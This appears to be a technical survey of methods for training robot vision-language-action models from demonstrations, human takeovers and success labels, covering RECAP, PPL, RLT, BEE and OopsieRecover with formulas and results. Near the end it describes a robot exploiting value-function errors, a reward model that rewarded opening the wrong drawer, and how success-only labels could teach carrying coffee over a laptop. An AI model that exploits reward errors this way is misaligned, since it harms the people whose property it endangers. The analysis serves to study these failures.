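Developers combine these methods because a robot trained only on demonstrations makes mistakes that nobody showed it how to undo, and one trained only on rewards may practise for a long time before it earns any. π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, learns from demonstrations, from people who take over the controls when it goes wrong, and from labels that record whether each attempt succeeded. The asterisk marks the version trained by reinforcement learning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They published the paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

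### One loop for three kinds of data

RECAP starts with pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which cover many tasks and several kinds of robot. For each new task it then works as follows:

1. The policy trains further on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake.
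3. A second network, the value function, trains on all the data collected for the task so far. It predicts how many steps the robot still needs to finish.
4. The policy trains on the same data, with a label on each action that tells it whether the action was better than expected.
5. The process returns to step 2.

The reward depends only on the success label and the time taken:

- −1 for every step before the last
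- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant

The return from any point in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. The method learns a value function V(o, ℓ), which predicts this return from the current observation and instruction. Nobody has to compare two attempts, and the method doesn't train a reward model on preferences.

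### Better or worse than expected

To judge an action, RECAP compares the value function's predictions before and after it. The result is the action's advantage:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ, ℓ) − V(oₜ, ℓ)

When training on a particular task, Amin and colleagues use n = 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts that an espresso will take another 1,000 steps, and a second later it predicts 920. The advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = +30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction had been 980, the advantage would be −30.

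A value function helps to trace a failure to its cause. In an example from Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), a robot picks up the portafilter of an espresso machine (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. A good value function predicts a worse result as soon as the robot grasps the handle badly, so the grasp gets the low advantage rather than the later insertion.

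RECAP then reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no label I, which is positive if A exceeds a threshold. The threshold usually lets about 40% of the practice data count as positive. The label goes into the policy's prompt as a short text after the instruction, and training minimises

L(π) = −E[log π(a | o, ℓ) + α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)]

This is behaviour cloning on all the data, good and bad, both with and without the label. In practice, training omits the label at random 30% of the time instead of setting α, and uses a flow-matching loss in place of the log-probability of continuous movements. When the robot runs, the label in the prompt is set to positive. π0.7 later used labels for speed and quality in much the same way.

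Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

π(a | I, o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ) · P(I | a, o, ℓ) / P(I | o, ℓ)

Suppose the robot has grasped the handle from above in 70% of past attempts and from the side in 30%. Of these, 20% of the grasps from above and 80% of those from the side were labelled positive. Positive grasps from above therefore make up 14% of all attempts (0.7 × 0.2), and positive grasps from the side make up 24% (0.3 × 0.8). A policy that has learned these frequencies will grasp from the side 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38) when prompted for a positive action.

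RECAP makes an exception when an operator takes over the robot. It labels all the operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always make good corrections.

### What practice added

The table shows how much practice each task involved and how the practice changed throughput, the number of successes per hour. The baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task.

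| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
| Fold eleven kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assemble and label a box | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |

On the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, the failure rate also fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues tested with button-up shirts. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break.

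The T-shirt result is the best evidence that practice with success labels works by itself, because the robot received no corrections during those two rounds. On the other tasks, Amin and colleagues did not compare training with and without takeovers, so we can't tell how much the takeovers contributed.

In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of about 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone, without any takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can fix a specific failure, but it is uncertain whether rewards alone did so.

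Physical Intelligence ran all these tests itself. Its robots still need people to label the attempts, take over when necessary and put everything back for the next try.

### A takeover says two things about the robot's plan

When an operator takes over, their actions show what to do in a situation the robot created. The takeover is also evidence that the robot's plan was worse than what the person did.

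In human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the robot and decides when to take control, and the policy then trains to copy what the person did. Unlike the original DAgger, this method doesn't need anyone to label actions afterwards. But Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) object in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* that it corrects the robot only in the states where the person was in control. The robot may make the same mistake a moment later, and the person has to step in again.

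Their own method, PPL, uses both kinds of information. It predicts where the robot will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws this path on a screen. If the path leads to trouble, the person takes over. Call the robot's planned action aᴿ and the person's action aᴴ. PPL assumes that the person would prefer aᴴ to aᴿ not only now but also in each of the next few predicted states. For a current state s and a predicted state s̃, training minimises the sum of two terms:

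−log π(aᴴ | s) − log σ(β log π(aᴴ | s̃) − β log π(aᴿ | s̃))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The first term trains the policy to copy the person. The second is the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of total rewards, so the preferences train the policy directly, without a reward model.

In a driving simulator with a program as the expert, the policy succeeded 81% of the time when trained with both copying and preferences, 42% with copying alone and 4% with preferences alone. A preference shows which of two actions is better, but it does not stop the policy from drifting towards a third action that nobody has judged. When a person supervised the training, PPL succeeded 76% of the time and the best competing method 46%. The person had to control the car for 29% of the steps instead of 49%.

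Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation, where it worked best with four predicted states. With fewer, it covers too little of the danger ahead, and with more, it assumes that the person would keep making the same correction long after the situation has changed. Like RECAP, PPL also assumes that the person's corrections are right.

The timing of a correction also carries information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a physical arm as it moved objects. They trained one value function on how people corrected the arm, ranking each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the robot's planned path. They trained another on when people stepped in. They assumed that the robot's behaviour had steadily worsened until then, so they ranked each moment before the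 correction above the next.

The value function based on how people corrected the arm was better at identifying the intended goal, while the one based on timing was better at predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. Together they did well on both tests, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Assuming instead that the behaviour first improved and then got worse gave poorer results on both.

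The study, published in November 2026, did not use these value functions to train a robot. Its goals were only positions in the workspace, which are much simpler than an owner's wishes about coffee and laptops. People also sometimes look away or react late, and the seconds before a takeover may then be misleading.

### When corrections are unreliable

A person steering a robot arm cannot control every joint with the same care. Two methods from 2026 handle the resulting corrections differently, but both keep a vision-language-action model fixed and train a small network to adjust its actions.

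Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, developed one of them, RLT, at Physical Intelligence. The small network trains to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Q predicts the discounted reward of carrying out the action chunk a in situation x, and ã is the chunk that the large model proposes. The network is therefore trained to produce chunks that have a high predicted reward and stay close to ã. When a person takes over, their action replaces ã, so the network learns to stay close to that action instead.

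On the hardest part of a screw-driving task, RLT raised the success rate from 20% to 65%. When the trained robot inserted an Ethernet cable, half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. If the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which none of the demonstrations had shown. A policy that copied the takeovers from the same training succeeded about as often, but its speed improved much less. This supports Physical Intelligence's view that corrections deal well with obvious mistakes, while speed and fine detail take practice.

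The other method, *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, September 2026), does not treat a person's action as the right answer. It estimates the average correction for each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint, and how much corrections vary there. It then measures how far the new policy strays from the corrected action:

ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

D is the number of dimensions, âᵢ is the large model's proposal plus the average correction, and σᵢ is the spread of the corrections. Training pushes ρ below a limit while using reinforcement learning to find actions that succeed. When people corrected a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, the spread was about three times as large for one joint as for another, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the joint that people corrected more consistently.

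The developers, most of them at the robot company AgiBot, compared BEE with RLT and with DSRL, which steers the large model by choosing the noise it starts from and can't use corrections. On each physical task, every method had 90 attempts. These are the success rates:

| Task | Starting policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
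| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

BEE's lead is large, but the charger and cloth figures cover only the final, precise phase of each task. RLT also has no public code, so Zhao, Yan and colleagues wrote their own version. With about three times as much practice, that version reached 96.7% on the charger task, so BEE's advantage on that task is mainly that it learns faster.

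Simply imitating the takeovers lowered success on the charger task from 90.0% to 63.3%. RECAP could face a similar problem because it labels every correction as positive. The assumption that corrections are good may hold for a company's trained operators, but an ordinary owner's corrections would probably be less consistent.

### A takeover with a reason

Unlike the methods above, *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) records why the person stepped in. The person explains the correction in a sentence, for example that a mug must stay upright as the robot puts it down. A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recording into a rule, written as a small program with a condition for when it applies and a cost for breaking it. If the rule doesn't give the seconds before the takeover a higher cost than the person's correction, the model revises it.

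When the robot runs, its unchanged policy generates several action chunks. The system predicts how each chunk would move the relevant objects and, when the rule applies, chooses the one with the lowest cost.

In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, while human-gated DAgger succeeded 28% of the time after at least as many corrections. In another test, a rule learned from a single correction kept the arm from hitting a coffee machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. On three tasks with a physical arm, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

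In the cup and laptop example, one takeover and a sentence might be enough to produce a rule that still works when the laptop moves. But the method's rules describe positions, not contact forces, and it can't choose a detour that isn't among the proposed actions.

### Doing without demonstrations of the task

Training a physical robot without starting from demonstrations takes many attempts and a lot of the operator's time. Zhao, Yan and colleagues also tested two methods that train a new policy from takeovers and rewards, without a large pretrained model. Neither method ever succeeded at hanging up the snack packet or placing the bowl, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. Such methods need far more than a few dozen attempts to learn tasks this long.

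Several newer projects replace robot demonstrations with videos of people. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (November 2026) learns dexterous manipulation this way. *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (September 2026) describes systems that take a video of a person doing the task as part of the prompt, along with the written instruction, so developers don't have to retrain the policy for each task. A video shows the order of the steps and where things should go, but usually not the forces or joint movements, and like any demonstration, it leaves out the person's reasons.

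*World Action Agent* (September 2026) relies more on general knowledge. It points out that training a vision-language model to output robot actions may weaken the model's general understanding. It therefore keeps the model general while involving it in decisions about how to handle objects. In two earlier systems of this kind, HAMSTER and ReKep, the model proposes a path or a set of constraints, and a separate program turns the proposal into movements. A general model may already have learned that coffee damages laptops, which the robot would otherwise have to learn from a demonstration or a correction.

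*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (September 2026) has a physical robot practise the separate parts of a long task through reinforcement learning, with as little human intervention as possible.

### What one kind of evidence repairs in another

Training on demonstrations produces a policy that sometimes succeeds, which gives reinforcement learning some rewards to learn from. If the policy never succeeds, as with the snack packet, a person can take over and help the robot reach its first successes. These takeovers also show the robot how to recover from mistakes, which demonstrations don't. Practice with rewards then makes the robot faster and more precise, sometimes beyond what its teachers can do.

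New success labels also help correct errors in the value function's predictions. If the robot exploits an error, people will label the resulting attempts as failures, and the next round of training can correct it. A fixed reward model, like the one that rewarded opening the wrong drawer, isn't corrected this way.

But RECAP's reward could teach the robot a harmful behaviour that the raters overlook, even when most demonstrations avoid it. Suppose the coffee robot moves at 10 centimetres per second, so that the straight line over the laptop takes 500 steps and the short detour takes 650. The robot goes straight 10% of the time, never spills, and gets a success label for every delivery. At the start, the value function predicts an average of 635 steps. After one second, or 50 steps, on the straight line, 450 steps remain, so the advantage is −50 − 450 + 635 = +135. On the detour, 600 remain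 and the advantage is −15. If 40% of the actions at this point count as positive, they will include all the straight ones, which will make up a quarter of the positive actions. After one round of training, the robot would carry coffee over the laptop about 25% of the time instead of 10%.

To stop a robot from carrying coffee over a laptop, a rater could mark such deliveries as failures, and an operator could take over and steer around the laptop. If demonstrators, operators and raters each overlooked the danger 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But the same people often do all three jobs, or follow the same written definition of success. If that definition requires only that the cup arrive, the three kinds of evidence will agree, and the robot will learn to take the coffee over the laptop.
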